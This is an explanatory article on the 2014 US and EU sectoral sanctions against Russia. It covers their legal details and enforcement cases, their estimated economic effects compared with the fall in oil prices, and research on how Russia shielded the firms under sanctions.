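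Haverly agreed to pay $75,375, out of a legal maximum of $590,282. In OFAC's view, the company had shown reckless disregard for the rules over the second invoice, and its managers had known about the conduct. But OFAC also found that the payments had done minimal harm to the aims of the sanctions, and said it would probably have licensed them if Haverly had asked. According to Aiyar, Stellmach and colleagues (2019), a team of lawyers, this was the first penalty OFAC had imposed under the sectoral sanctions on Russia. It came nearly five years after the first listings.

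The penalty is easier to defend for the second invoice than for the first, because a false date on an invoice can hide forbidden credit, and OFAC could hardly ignore that. The first delay came from a tax form and gave Rosneft little that resembled long-term finance. The rule also put the legal risk on the American supplier, although Rosneft was the one paying late. A cautious supplier had good reason to demand payment in advance or refuse to sell to Rosneft, so the rule probably discouraged some trade that the directives were meant to allow.

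### The European version

*Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* is the European counterpart of the directives. From 1 August 2014, it barred Europeans from dealing in new shares, or new bonds and similar securities that ran for more than 90 days, issued by five state-owned banks (Sberbank, VTB, Gazprombank, VEB and the Russian Agricultural Bank). In September the EU cut the limit to 30 days and extended it to ordinary loans. It also added three oil companies (Rosneft, Transneft and Gazprom Neft) and three arms makers (Oboronprom, United Aircraft Corporation and Uralvagonzavod).

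For the EU to list an oil company, the company had to be under state control, have more than 1 trillion roubles in assets, and earn at least half its revenue from selling or transporting oil. The revenue test spared companies that mainly sold gas. Novatek, which the United States had listed in July, is not on the European list, and neither is Gazprom. The United States had also blocked Uralvagonzavod in July, while the EU only restricted its borrowing.

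Europe's rules were in some ways stricter than those of the United States. Europe limited the oil companies' new debt to 30 days, when the American limit was 90, and barred Europeans from buying their new shares. From November 2017 the United States had the tighter limit for banks, at 14 days, but its limit for oil companies was 60 days, still twice Europe's.

The largest European exception was for trade. Europeans could still lend to a listed company for more than 30 days if the documented purpose of the loan was to finance legal trade in goods or non-financial services between the EU and another country, including Russia. A French bank could lend Gazprom Neft €50 million for three years to buy German trucks, but an American bank could not. Because the exception covered only loans, the French bank could not buy a three-year bond from Gazprom Neft, even if the company promised to spend the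 money on the same trucks. The European Commission's *Commission Guidance Note on the Implementation of Certain Provisions of Regulation (EU)* (2017) explains that the exception was meant to protect legitimate EU trade, and that the goods had to start or end their journey in the EU rather than merely pass through it.

The EU's restrictions covered listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries outside the EU, but not those inside it. A Sberbank subsidiary in Vienna could borrow from a French bank for five years, while one in Istanbul could borrow for only 30 days. The French bank had to refuse the loan to the Vienna subsidiary if it knew the money would end up with Sberbank in Moscow. Europeans could also make longer loans to provide emergency funding for a listed bank's subsidiary in the EU. These provisions created a possible way around the sanctions, but they reduced the risk that a bank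 would fail in Europe and its customers would lose their money.

Existing credit lines caused confusion in Europe that the American rules had largely avoided. The September text treated a loan as new if the borrower drew the money after 12 September 2014. Clifford Chance's *Expanded EU sectoral sanctions targeting Russia* (2014) pointed out that this suggested a European bank could not pay out any more money even under a contract signed years before. In December the EU amended the regulation to allow such drawdowns if the parties had agreed all the terms, including a final repayment date, before 12 September and had not changed them since.

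The European Commission, unlike OFAC, did not treat a delayed payment for goods or services as a loan unless the delay was a way of getting around the ban. Unusually long payment terms, or terms that had grown much longer since September 2014, could be a sign of evasion. Under this reading, Haverly's first invoice would probably have caused no trouble in Europe.

On other points the Commission was stricter than OFAC, or less clear. It said a series of rollovers of 30 days or less might count as evasion, depending on the facts, so a European bank making monthly loans to VTB had less certainty than an American one. It also said a European lender could not forgive a listed company's old debt. The Commission considered forgiveness even more helpful to the company than a new loan, because the company would keep the money without having to repay it.

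Like the United States, the EU kept payments open. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 960/2014* (2014), the September amendment, lists deposits, payments, insurance and loans made by the listed companies among the services that the financial restrictions did not cover. The EU also restricted "financial assistance" for certain exports to Russia, but the European Court of Justice read this restriction narrowly after Rosneft challenged the British law that enforced the measures. In March 2017 the court held that a bank does not give such assistance merely by processing a payment, according to National Law Review.

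The European oil rules covered the same three kinds of project as Directive 4. European companies could not provide drilling, well testing or certain other services for these projects, and they needed permission to export items such as drill pipe. The rules applied whichever Russian company ran the project, while Directive 4 applied only if one of its five named companies took part. But Europe let its companies finish work under contracts signed before the sanctions, while Americans had 14 days to wind down such work.

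### Standard Chartered's loans to DenizBank

Each EU member state enforced the regulation within its own territory. In Britain, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, enforced it. OFSI's largest case under these rules concerned loans from Standard Chartered, a London-based bank, to DenizBank. Sberbank owned almost all of DenizBank, which was outside the EU, so European banks could not lend to it for more than 30 days unless an exception applied. The EU had not matched the American exemption for DenizBank.

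Standard Chartered knew this and stopped financing trade through DenizBank when the sanctions began. It then created internal exemptions for loans that it believed the trade exception covered. OFSI's *Report of Penalty for Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2020) found that the bank had set up the exemptions badly. Between April 2015 and January 2018, the bank made 102 loans to DenizBank. Seventy of them, worth more than £266 million, were illegal because they financed trade with no real link to the EU.

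OFSI could fine only breaches after 1 April 2017, when it gained the power to impose fines. That left 21 of Standard Chartered's loans, worth £97.4 million. OFSI set two fines totalling £31.5 million, after a 30 percent discount because the bank had reported itself. The bank asked for a review by a government minister, who agreed that the breach belonged in the "most serious" category but found that the bank had acted in good faith and had not broken the rules deliberately. He cut the total to £20.47 million, which the bank paid.

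Whether a loan was legal depended on where the goods were going, but this made little difference to DenizBank, which received credit either way. The EU made this distinction to protect its own exporters and importers. Lenders therefore had to trace the route of each shipment to know whether they could finance it. A ban on all loans of more than 30 days would have been simpler to obey and enforce, but European companies would have lost some sales.

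## How did the loss of long-term credit hurt the Russian economy?

Russian banks and companies that could no longer replace their foreign loans had to pay them back. They bought dollars, drew on savings abroad, cut investment or turned to the state, which together weakened the rouble and slowed the economy. Most estimates put the damage at roughly 1 to 3 percent of Russia's annual output within the first few years. But the price of oil halved in the same months, which probably did much more harm.

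### From a lost rollover to a weaker economy

Imagine again a company that owes foreign lenders $5 billion and must repay $1 billion a year, in quarterly payments of $250 million. Once it can no longer roll over its debts, it has to find the first $250 million within three months, so the pressure starts at once. But at the end of that quarter it still has the use of $4.75 billion, or 95 percent of the money. After three years it has repaid $3 billion.

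How soon this hurts depends on the company's savings. With $1.5 billion in spare cash, it could make six quarterly payments without changing its plans. For the seventh it would need another source of money, and each one spreads the strain to other people:

- It can buy dollars with roubles. If many borrowers do this at once, the rouble falls and imports cost more. An oil exporter has much the same effect when it keeps its dollars for its lenders instead of selling them for roubles.
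- It can postpone a new factory or oilfield, in which case its suppliers lose orders.
- It can borrow from a Russian bank or the government, which leaves less credit for other firms or uses up public money.

A weaker rouble then makes the next dollar payment harder for any company that earns roubles. A $250 million payment costs 8.75 billion roubles at 35 roubles to the dollar and 15 billion at 60.

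In *The impact of financial sanctions on the Russian economy*, the Moscow economists Gurvich and Prilepskiy (2015) calculated how much of their maturing foreign debt Russian borrowers replaced. In 2013, borrowers raised about $120 for every $100 that fell due, so their total debt grew. The table shows what happened after the first sectoral listings for all Russian borrowers, whether or not they were on a sanctions list.

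| Period | Banks: new foreign borrowing per $100 falling due | Other companies: new foreign borrowing per $100 falling due |
|---|---|---|
| April–December 2013 (average) | $120 | $120 |
| July–September 2014 | $56 | $93 |
| October–December 2014 | $19 | $74 |
| January–March 2015 | $7 | $60 |
| April–June 2015 | $5 | $98 |

Banks lost nearly all their new foreign credit within a year, while other companies had almost recovered by summer 2015. Banks also felt the loss sooner because about a quarter of their foreign debt was short-term, compared with about a twentieth of other companies' debt. Gurvich and Prilepskiy estimated that the sanctions cost Russian borrowers about $60 billion a year in foreign credit, and that banks accounted for almost three quarters of that loss.

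The banks repaid their debts mostly from their foreign assets. They cut these assets by nearly $30 billion in the third quarter of 2014, ahead of large repayments due in the fourth. Over the first year of sanctions they cut them by about $40 billion in total, close to the $44 billion of debt they had failed to replace. Russian banks had held $309 billion in foreign assets in July 2014, so in theory they could have continued for years, although they could not have sold everything quickly. These assets are one reason the loss of credit did less damage than its size suggests.

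### Why unlisted borrowers lost credit too

OFAC put only six banks on the SSI List in 2014, but the loss of credit spread well beyond them. In the second half of that year, the three largest listed banks (Sberbank, VTB and Gazprombank) paid off $11.2 billion in foreign bonds and syndicated loans, which several banks make together. The foreign liabilities of the whole Russian banking sector fell by $30.8 billion in the same period. Gurvich and Prilepskiy concluded that the indirect effect on banks' borrowing might have been twice as large as the direct effect. The comparison is rough because the $11.2 billion figure leaves out the other listed banks and other kinds of loan.

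Figures from Russia's central bank support this. The foreign debt of Russian banks and companies fell by $83.6 billion in those six months, and mostly state-owned borrowers accounted for only about half of the fall. Some of the decline occurred because a weaker rouble reduced the dollar value of debts in roubles, not because borrowers owed fewer roubles.

Lenders had good reasons to avoid Russian borrowers whom they could still legally finance. New sanctions could reach a borrower before it repaid a five-year loan, and by August 2014 the United States had already extended its list once. American or European regulators might also interpret the existing rules more broadly, or Russia might stop its companies from sending money abroad. Lenders in Asia, which had imposed few sanctions of its own, worried about how American regulators would react if they replaced Western lenders.

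Even business that the sanctions allowed became slower and more expensive. OSW (2016), a Polish research institute that studies Eastern Europe, reported that Western firms had introduced meticulous checks on payments involving Russians.

Companies that were not under sanctions also suffered when their bank was. In *The Price of War*, a study of three waves of sanctions on Russia, Mamonov and Pestova (2023) examined about 300 syndicated loans made in Russia between 2011 and 2017. After the 2014 sanctions, groups of lenders that included at least one sanctioned bank cut their lending by 72 percent compared with groups that did not, and charged 1.4 percentage points more interest.

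Investors seem to have expected the sanctions to hurt untargeted firms too. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2017) describes a study by Stone of share prices at Russia's 11 largest energy firms and banks. Sanctions news lowered prices across the targeted sectors, and Stone found no significant difference between targeted and untargeted firms within a sector. With only 11 companies, he could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, sanctions that named only a handful of borrowers appear to have made foreign money scarcer for most of these firms.

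### Rosneft and the rouble crisis of December 2014

Real debts rarely fall due as evenly as in the example above. Rosneft had borrowed heavily in 2013 to buy a rival, TNK-BP, for $55 billion. Much of that borrowing was short-term, according to The Moscow Times (2015), and Rosneft had more debt than any other Russian company. It had to repay a loan of nearly $7 billion by 21 December 2014, International Business Times reported. Before July it could have replaced that loan with a new long-term one from abroad, but the American and European limits ruled that out.

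Rosneft turned to lenders at home, raising 625 billion roubles (about $11 billion) through a new issue of rouble bonds. On 11 December, it set an interest rate of 11.9 percent on most of the issue, which was meant to help pay off its debts, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Oil Giant Rosneft Sets Coupon for Issue of Ruble Bonds* (2014).

Rosneft's bonds paid less than Russian government bonds of similar length, as the World Economic Forum's *Understanding Russia's currency troubles* (2014) pointed out. This looked odd because investors normally want a higher return from a company than from its government, since the company is more likely to default. The central bank had also agreed to accept the bonds as security for loans it made. It usually announced such decisions for several companies at once, but this time it named only Rosneft, according to Business Insider's *Russian central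 bank admits massive Rosneft bond sale fuelled the ruble crash*. Analysts believed that state banks had bought the bonds and passed them to the central bank in return for cash.

Many traders concluded that the central bank was creating roubles for Rosneft, and that Rosneft would soon sell them for dollars. Rosneft denied this and said the money was for projects in Russia. Even if that was true, the borrowing could still have left the currency market with fewer dollars, just as buying them would have. An oil exporter that pays its Russian bills with borrowed roubles can keep its export dollars for its foreign lenders instead of selling them for roubles.

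The rouble had already fallen with the oil price through the autumn, and in November the central bank largely stopped defending it and let it float. On 11 December the bank raised its main interest rate to 10.5 percent. In a statement that day, its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, blamed rising inflation partly on the falling rouble and partly on trade restrictions, which included Russia's own ban on Western food (*Statement by Bank of Russia Governor Elvira S. Nabiullina*, 2014).

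The panic came on Monday, 15 December. In the early hours of Tuesday the central bank raised its interest rate again, from 10.5 to 17 percent, to make holding roubles more attractive. The rouble kept falling and passed 80 to the dollar that day, compared with an average of about 32 in 2013. According to OSW, the bank also spent more than $8 billion defending the rouble in the first half of December.

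Sergei Guriyev, a Russian economist living in Paris, blamed the rouble's fall on what he called a bailout of Rosneft (*State Firm Bailouts Are Killing Russia’s Ruble*, 2014). He argued that the price of oil held steady on 15 December, while the rouble and Russian shares lost 30 percent in the next 24 hours. Nabiullina, the head of Russia's central bank, partly agreed. She told an interviewer that the deal was opaque and an additional cause of the turmoil, but "not the main one" (*Russian Central Bank Head Blames Rosneft for Historic Ruble Crash*, The Moscow Times, 2015).

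The timing Guriev points to is good evidence that the bond triggered the worst day, but it explains less well why the rouble was so fragile by then. OSW listed several causes, including the large corporate debts due that month and a loss of trust in the central bank, which had failed to control inflation or steady the currency. The sanctions contributed because they kept companies from refinancing those debts in the usual way. But Rosneft and other exporters would have had many more dollars to repay them if oil prices had not fallen.

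The government then pressed five large state-owned companies to cut their net foreign assets to the October level by 1 March 2015, which in practice meant selling foreign currency. The rouble recovered some of its losses. In January Rosneft sold another 400 billion roubles of bonds, again promising not to use the money to buy foreign currency, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Rosneft Places $6 Billion Bond to Finance Production Program* (2015).

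The central bank's 17 percent interest rate made borrowing expensive for every firm and household in Russia, including those with no foreign debt. The weak rouble also raised prices. In the summer of 2015, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that Russian consumer prices would average 15.6 percent higher that year than in 2014, and that the volume of imports would fall by more than a fifth.

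### Why the damage is hard to separate from the fall in oil prices

Russia's economy shrank by 2.5 percent in 2015 and 0.2 percent in 2016, according to Bruegel (2019), a research institute in Brussels, although later IMF figures show slight growth in 2016. To say how much of the downturn was due to sanctions, economists have to estimate how Russia would have done without them, which is difficult because the oil price also fell. Oil and gas made up about two thirds of Russia's goods exports and supplied half of federal tax revenue, as Korhonen (2019) notes in a survey of the research, so the price fall was a massive shock in itself.

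The two shocks also worked in similar ways. Cheaper oil brought fewer dollars into Russia, and the sanctions forced companies to send more out. Both weakened the rouble, raised prices and made lenders nervous, and the central bank raised interest rates in response to both. They may also have made each other worse, since a company whose export income has just halved finds it much harder to repay a foreign loan. If so, part of the damage can't be attributed to either shock alone.

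Bruegel found that Russia's recession was deeper than those of most other oil exporters, but the difference cannot simply be attributed to sanctions. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states increased public spending sharply when oil prices fell, while Russia was more cautious. Russia's growth had also slowed before the crisis, from 3.4 percent in 2012 to 1.3 percent in 2013.

The IMF published one of the first estimates in its regular review of the Russian economy, *Russian Federation 2015 Article IV Consultation* (2015). It estimated that the sanctions and Russia's food ban might at first reduce output by 1 to 1.5 percent. If they lasted, the total loss might reach 9 percent over the medium term, because Russia would invest less and import less technology. In a summary of the review, the IMF (2015) warned that these results were very uncertain. They were forecasts from a general model and did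 not measure what had already happened.

Gurvich and Prilepskiy estimated how much foreign capital Russia would normally have received in each quarter, given its oil income, growth and debts falling due, and treated the shortfall as the effect of sanctions. They left out the last quarter of 2014 because they thought the panic could not be modelled. They then compared four scenarios for the years to 2017, with oil at $100 or about $50 a barrel, and with or without sanctions.

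One study estimated that the sanctions would reduce the flow of foreign money into Russia by about $280 billion between 2014 and 2017. The net loss would be $160–170 billion, because Russians would also send less money abroad and bring some back. By 2017 the sanctions would leave output 2.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, while the fall in oil prices would lower it by about 8 points, 3.3 times as much. These estimates depend heavily on treating 2013 as a normal year for borrowing. If Russians would have borrowed less after 2013 anyway, as the slowdown suggests, the true effect of the sanctions was smaller.

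Other early studies also found that oil had the larger effect. According to Ahn and Ludema's summary, Dreger and colleagues (2015) compared the rouble's movements with the oil price and an index of sanctions news. They found that oil was the main cause of the rouble's fall, while unexpected sanctions news may have made its swings larger. Dreger and colleagues did not estimate the effect on output, but Ahn and Ludema did in a 2016 paper quoted by Kyiv Post. They found that oil explained the "vast majority" of the fall in Russia's output and imports, leaving little for sanctions to explain. They added that some other, positive influence might have hidden a larger effect from sanctions.

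Ahn (2021) later gave a much higher figure in *The Real Russia ‘Reset’*. He added up the revenue that sanctioned firms had lost compared with similar firms and reached about $95 billion, or 4.2 percent of Russia's output in 2013. Including what the government spent to protect favoured firms, the total came to about $180 billion, or 8 percent. These figures do not measure lost output. If a sanctioned firm loses a contract to a Russian rival, its revenue falls but the country may produce just as much. Revenue also includes the cost of supplies bought from other firms, which output figures exclude to avoid double counting. Both findings can therefore be right, because sanctioned firms could lose heavily while the effect on the whole economy was small.

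The IMF's *Russian Federation 2019 Article IV Consultation* (2019) made a new estimate using five years of data. Russia's economy had grown by an average of only 0.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2018, about 2 percentage points less than the IMF had forecast in 2013. In the IMF's models, sanctions and cheaper oil together accounted for 0.8 points of the yearly shortfall, and the responses of markets and the Russian authorities accounted for another 0.3. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 2019/33* (2019), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, gives the split as 0.2 points for sanctions and 0.6 for oil. Over five years, the sanctions' share adds up to about 1 percent of output.

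That is far below the 9 percent that the IMF had considered possible in 2015. The 9 percent was an upper limit over a period the IMF did not define, so the later figure does not strictly refute it. Almost half of the shortfall also remained unexplained. The IMF suggested structural problems or errors in its own forecast as possible causes, but slow damage from lost technology and investment may also have contributed.

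Mamonov and Pestova used a different method to estimate the effect of the credit limits. They looked for months in which Russia's foreign debt shrank while its borrowing costs rose, after allowing for export prices and interest rates. This combination suggests that foreign lenders were pulling back, because borrowing costs tend to fall when companies simply want to borrow less. The two economists found large shocks of this kind in 2014 and estimated that they reduced Russia's output by at most 0.8 percent over 2014 and 2015.

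They also estimated the effect of all the sanctions together, including those on trade and technology, from daily changes in the yields on Russia's dollar bonds around each announcement. This gave a loss of up to 3.2 percent over the same two years. The higher figure calls for more caution because governments usually announced sanctions when the fighting in Ukraine was getting worse, and bad news from the war could push up yields by itself. Even so, their earlier paper, *Should we care?* (Pestova and Mamonov), also suggests that sanctions mattered. It found that the fall in oil prices alone could not explain how deep Russia's downturn was.

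Lost trade seems to have been a minor part of the damage. *Quantifying the Partial and General Equilibrium Effects of Sanctions on Russia* uses a model of world trade and estimates that the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures between 2014 and 2019 reduced Russia's real income by 0.3 percent.

All these economists found that the sanctions did some harm, and those who compared them directly with the fall in oil prices found that the fall in oil prices did much more. Gurvich and Prilepskiy and the IMF's 2019 review used quite different models, but both put the effect of oil at about three times that of sanctions. The economists agree less on how much output Russia lost to the sanctions. A loss of 1 to 3 percent is serious, but Russia could bear it, and it would have been much harder to see without the fall in oil prices.

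In *Do Sanctions Backfire?*, Rios, Barba and Gianmoena (2026) compared 129 countries from 2000 to 2024 to study how sanctions on Russia affected the states that imposed them, separating the 2014 sanctions from the much harsher ones of 2022. They found no robust evidence that the sanctioning states lost output per person, although their consumer prices rose after 2022. For 2014, this fits the officials' hope of finding measures that would hurt Russia more than the West.

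### ExxonMobil and the Kara Sea

Directive 4, the American ban on help with difficult oil projects, worked even more slowly. When it took effect in September 2014, ExxonMobil and Rosneft were drilling their first well together in the Kara Sea, off Russia's Arctic coast. The Treasury gave ExxonMobil until 10 October, two weeks beyond the general deadline, to close the well safely. At the end of September Rosneft announced that the two companies had found oil there, but ExxonMobil had to leave. In 2018, with the field still undeveloped, ExxonMobil said it would withdraw from its exploration ventures with Rosneft.

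The ban therefore stopped one of the most ambitious projects it covered. It had little visible effect on Russia's total oil output, because an Arctic field takes many years to develop and the Kara Sea well would not have produced oil for sale by 2018 even without the ban. In their conference presentation *The Russian economy*, Gurvich and Prilepskiy (2017) expected the bans on Arctic and shale equipment to affect output only in the longer term.

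The IMF's figures fit that view. Growth in oil production added 1.3 percentage points a year to Russia's economic growth from 2003 to 2008, about 0.3 points from 2009 to 2013, and about 0.2 points from 2014 to 2018, so most of the slowdown came before 2014. These figures don't show how much Arctic or shale oil Russia would have produced later with Western help. That amount is also hard to estimate because oil prices fell, and at $50 a barrel some of these expensive projects might have stalled even if ExxonMobil had been free to stay.

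## Who bore the cost, and how did Russia protect itself?

The Russian government shifted much of the cost of the sanctions away from the companies that the United States and Europe had targeted. It gave those companies contracts, subsidies and loans, at the expense of taxpayers and less favoured firms. Economists disagree about whether the sanctioned companies were still harmed or ended up doing better than their rivals. Western exporters also lost sales, partly because Russia banned imports of their food. By 2022 Russia had also cut its foreign debt and built its own payment systems, which protected it better against the 2014 sanctions than against new ones.

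### How sanctioned firms did against their peers

In April 2014, weeks after the Treasury blocked Bank Rossiya, the Russian government gave the bank the sole contract to service the country's $36 billion wholesale electricity market. In November, VTB asked for $5.4 billion in state capital to make up for its losses from sanctions. Ahn and Ludema cite both cases in a 2017 draft of their study, which the *European Economic Review* published in 2020. They examined whether sanctions hurt the targeted companies and whether Russia systematically protected some of them.

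The study covers everyone the United States or the European Union sanctioned over Ukraine between March 2014 and December 2016, plus companies tied to sanctioned businesspeople. Of these 584 targets, 545 appeared in a commercial database of company accounts. The study also includes 2,392 subsidiaries of these firms. It compares them with about 78,000 other firms from the same countries and industries, tracking all of them from 2012 to 2016.

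Their method is known as difference-in-differences. Suppose a sanctioned pipe maker's revenue falls from $100 million to $60 million, while the revenue of similar unsanctioned pipe makers falls from $100 million to $80 million. Cheap oil and a weak rouble probably hurt all of them, so the method blames sanctions only for the gap between $60 million and $80 million, a loss of 25 percent. For thousands of firms at once, the calculation looks like this:

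log of revenue = firm effect + effect of country, industry and year + β × sanctioned + error

The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as size. The second term accounts for whatever affected all firms in the same industry and country in a given year. "Sanctioned" is 0 before a firm comes under sanctions and 1 afterwards, so β measures how far the firm then diverges from its peers. For revenue, Ahn and Ludema estimated β at −0.30, a fall of about 26 percent. Sanctioned firms also lost about half of their assets and a third of their employees relative to other firms.

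Firms under sectoral sanctions lost about 27 percent of their revenue, and firms tied to a blocked businessperson lost about 35 percent. Oddly, firms that were themselves blocked, which is the harshest sanction, showed no measurable loss of revenue. Ahn and Ludema suggest that foreign partners may have stopped dealing with whole industries, such as arms, in which case the comparison firms suffered too and the gap disappeared. When they compared firms across broader industries, the blocked firms showed a modest loss of assets but still no loss of revenue.

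### The shield in simple algebra

State protection could also explain why some targets did well. Ahn and Ludema call this shielding, and they built a model to show who pays for it. In the model, sanctions cut a firm off from some of its foreign supplies, so each unit of output costs more to make. Let c be the cost of a unit compared with its cost before the sanctions, so that c starts at 1. If sales fall by 2 percent whenever the price rises by 1 percent, the model comes down to two short formulas:

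- The firm's profit is a/c − F.
- The government's benefit from the firm is b/c.

Here a stands for demand from private customers, F for fixed costs such as rent, and b for how much the government values the firm's goods beyond what they cost to make. Suppose a is $200 million, b and F are each $100 million, and sanctions raise the unit cost, c, by a quarter to 1.25. The firm's profit then falls from $100 million to $60 million, and the government's benefit from $100 million to $80 million.

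The outcome changes if the government needs the firm so badly that it could credibly threaten to take it over, because the firm then cannot bargain. The government collects all the firm's profit in good years and covers its losses in bad ones, so the owners have no profit to lose to sanctions. The government's benefit is now (a + b)/c − F, which falls from $200 million to $140 million.

| | Before sanctions | After sanctions | Loss |
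|---|---|---|---|
| Unshielded firm: firm's profit | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Unshielded firm: government's benefit | $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| Shielded firm: firm's profit | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Shielded firm: government's benefit | $200 million | $140 million | $60 million |

The total loss is $60 million either way, and shielding only moves the firm's share to the government. A sanctioning state that wants to pressure the government may therefore be wise to target firms that the government will rescue. Former senior American officials told Ahn and Ludema that they had deliberately chosen firms that Russia could and would shield.

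To test the model, Ahn and Ludema identified firms that Russia was likely to protect by combining three official Russian lists, of companies important to national security, companies important to the economy and jobs, and the largest financial institutions. This gave 374 "strategic" firms, 40 of which were under sanctions. On average, these 40 lost no revenue compared with their peers. They lost assets and staff, but only about half as much as other sanctioned firms. This fits the model, in which the government tops up a firm's income but the firm still produces less because its costs have risen.

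But the estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 firms. The 95 percent margin of error runs from almost no protection of revenue to nearly twice what was needed to cancel the loss. The cost of this protection is just as uncertain. The 2017 draft put it at $13 billion or more, while Ahn's 2022 slides put it at $77 billion, or about 45 percent of the total harm.

The model also doesn't trace costs beyond the government's budget. A government that spends $60 million on a shielded company can raise taxes, cut services or print money, passing the cost on to people who had nothing to do with Ukraine. The slides acknowledge this and advise Western governments to tell the Russian public that their own leaders had shifted the harm onto them.

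### Evidence that sanctioned firms gained

A larger study, Nigmatulina's *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost* (2023), had a much more surprising result. It used the accounts of more than 600,000 firms operating in Russia from 2012 to 2020 and found that sanctioned firms ended up with 38 percent more capital (such as buildings, machines and vehicles) than if they had followed the path of other firms. Their revenue rose by about 23 percent and their profits by about 13 percent, also relative to other firms.

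Nigmatulina found gains in every version of the paper, but their size varies. In 2022 she put them at 35 percent for capital and 21 percent for revenue. In the abstract of another version, which covered more than 900,000 firms, she reported a 60 percent gain in capital for state-owned firms alone.

Her method resembles Ahn and Ludema's. She compared each sanctioned firm with others in the same narrow industry and year, and allowed for different trends among large and small firms. Because the United States added firms over several years, she could also compare firms already under sanctions with firms sanctioned later. Capital began to rise around the time a firm came under sanctions. Revenue had started to rise earlier, so the gain in revenue is less certain.

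Nigmatulina then looked for the source of the gains. After being sanctioned, firms were about 5 percentage points more likely to win government contracts, and the value of contracts rose by about 40 percent among firms that had them. Short-term loans grew by around 10 percent. Subsidies also increased, but her data on their size cover only 12 sanctioned firms. She also describes larger rescues, including a programme to strengthen the banks' capital, which she estimates at 1.2 percent of GDP.

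Firms under the milder sectoral sanctions gained about as much as blocked firms. Revenue rose more for firms with strategic status and for suppliers to the military. On this evidence, the state more than compensated firms for their losses from sanctions. Ahn and Ludema's model cannot explain this because the government in it never pays a firm more than necessary.

The extra capital mostly went to firms that used it poorly. Even before 2014, the firms later sanctioned produced less per rouble of capital than others in their industries. Suppose an extra 100 roubles of equipment would add 10 roubles a year to output at a favoured state company and 20 at an ordinary private one. Moving the equipment to the state company costs the country 10 roubles of output a year, even if the state company's accounts improve.

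Nigmatulina estimated that such shifts lowered Russia's productivity (its output from a given amount of capital and labour) by 0.33 percent, or by up to 1 percent under other assumptions. In Russia's 2014 economy, the lower figure is worth about $7 billion a year. That loss is small compared with what Russia lost from the fall in oil prices, but it fell on people and firms that the sanctions were designed to spare.

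### Why the two studies disagree

Nigmatulina gives two reasons for the difference. First, about a quarter of the firms in Ahn and Ludema's data were outside Russia, some of them owned by Russians whose foreign assets Western governments had frozen. The Russian government had less reason and less power to rescue these firms than firms in Russia. Second, their data ended in 2016, before much of the help had time to show up in company accounts.

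A third study suggests that the first reason matters more. Keerati's *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions* compared 650 sanctioned firms with nearly 8,000 others, all of them Russian companies or the Russian operations of foreign ones. The data cover 2013 to 2016, ending when Ahn and Ludema's do. The assets of sanctioned firms shrank by 29 percent less than those of the others. If help had been slow to arrive, this study should have found losses too.

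The choice of comparison firms may also matter. Ahn and Ludema's sanctioned firms had about 1,350 employees on average, while their unsanctioned firms had 48. Large and small firms can fare very differently in a recession, regardless of sanctions. But Ahn and Ludema still found losses when they matched each sanctioned firm with an unsanctioned one of similar size. Keerati left out firms with less than $50 million in assets and also ran tests that allowed for size.

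All three studies measure how firms did relative to each other, so they don't show whether sanctioned firms gained in absolute terms. Suppose a sanctioned firm's assets fall from $100 million to $90 million while an unsanctioned firm's fall from $100 million to $70 million. The sanctioned firm is now about 29 percent larger than the other, even though it shrank. The sanctions may have hurt both firms, and hurt the unsanctioned one more.

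Keerati thinks this happened through the credit market. Before 2014 a few large companies borrowed cheaply abroad, and most others borrowed at home. The sanctions stopped almost all new long-term foreign borrowing by their targets, which then turned to Russian lenders. This raised interest rates, and banks that didn't have enough money to lend to everyone favored large borrowers that looked safe, many of them sanctioned. Smaller companies could not get loans. In Keerati's model, Russian households lost about 1 percent of their welfare.

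On this account the banks acted mostly out of self-interest. Nigmatulina argues instead that their lending may have been a form of government protection, since the state owns most of Russia's large banks. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a state bank might have lent to Rosneft both because Rosneft looked safe and because the Kremlin wanted the loan made. In either case, the cost fell largely on firms that no Western government had named.

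The studies of firms inside Russia are probably a better guide to the sanctions' effects there. Ahn and Ludema's larger point still holds, since someone had to pay for the help, but it is less clear that the government itself bore the cost.

### Banks and energy companies

The owners of politically connected firms seem to have escaped much of the harm. In *The Impact of Foreign Sanctions on Firm Performance in Russia*, Huynh, Hoang and Ongena (2022) studied 788 Russian companies listed between 2000 and 2019, excluding banks. They found that sanctions lowered the return on assets of firms outside the energy sector, which also invested less and paid more to raise money. Energy companies and firms with links to oligarchs close to Putin were unaffected.

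There are reasons to doubt the finding about energy companies. For their main estimate, Huynh and colleagues used the number of foreign sanctions on Russia in force each year, which was the same for every firm, whether or not it was a target. In another test, they treated energy firms as unaffected by the 2014 sanctions, although Rosneft and Novatek were among the first four companies on the SSI List. The weak rouble also limited the damage to energy exporters' profits, independently of state help, because they earned dollars and paid many of their costs in roubles.

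Connections appear to have mattered for banks too. Huynh and colleagues cite work by Mamonov, Pestova and Ongena on the financial sanctions on Russian banks between 2014 and 2019. The effect on a bank, or how well it anticipated the sanctions, depended on its physical distance from the Kremlin. A bank with offices nearby might have had better contacts, earlier warning or more hope of a rescue, but we can't tell from distance alone which of these helped.

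Some firms seem to have prepared even before 2014. Huynh and colleagues found unusual stockpiling and share buybacks in the years before the seizure of Crimea, and again before the 2022 invasion. This doesn't necessarily mean that managers knew of the plans, since companies buy back shares for many reasons, but it makes it harder to treat the sanctions as a complete surprise.

### What the sanctions cost the West

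European exporters lost business in Russia because of the sanctions, Russia's response to them and the recession, and these causes are hard to separate. Ahn and Ludema summarise a 2016 paper in which the economists Crozet and Hinz used monthly trade figures for whole countries and for individual French firms. Crozet and Hinz found large falls in trade between Russia and many EU countries, which they called "collateral damage". But according to Ahn and Ludema, Crozet and Hinz also acknowledged that oil prices, Russia's weak economy and political uncertainty caused most of the fall.

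The data on French firms are useful because it can be hard to tell from national figures how sanctions cut trade. A French exporter of farm machinery may lose a sale because Russia's currency has collapsed, a bank will no longer finance the shipment, or the customer fears new sanctions, and the national totals show the same loss in each case. With monthly data on firms, researchers can see when sales stopped and for which products, although they still have to estimate how much each firm would have sold without the conflict.

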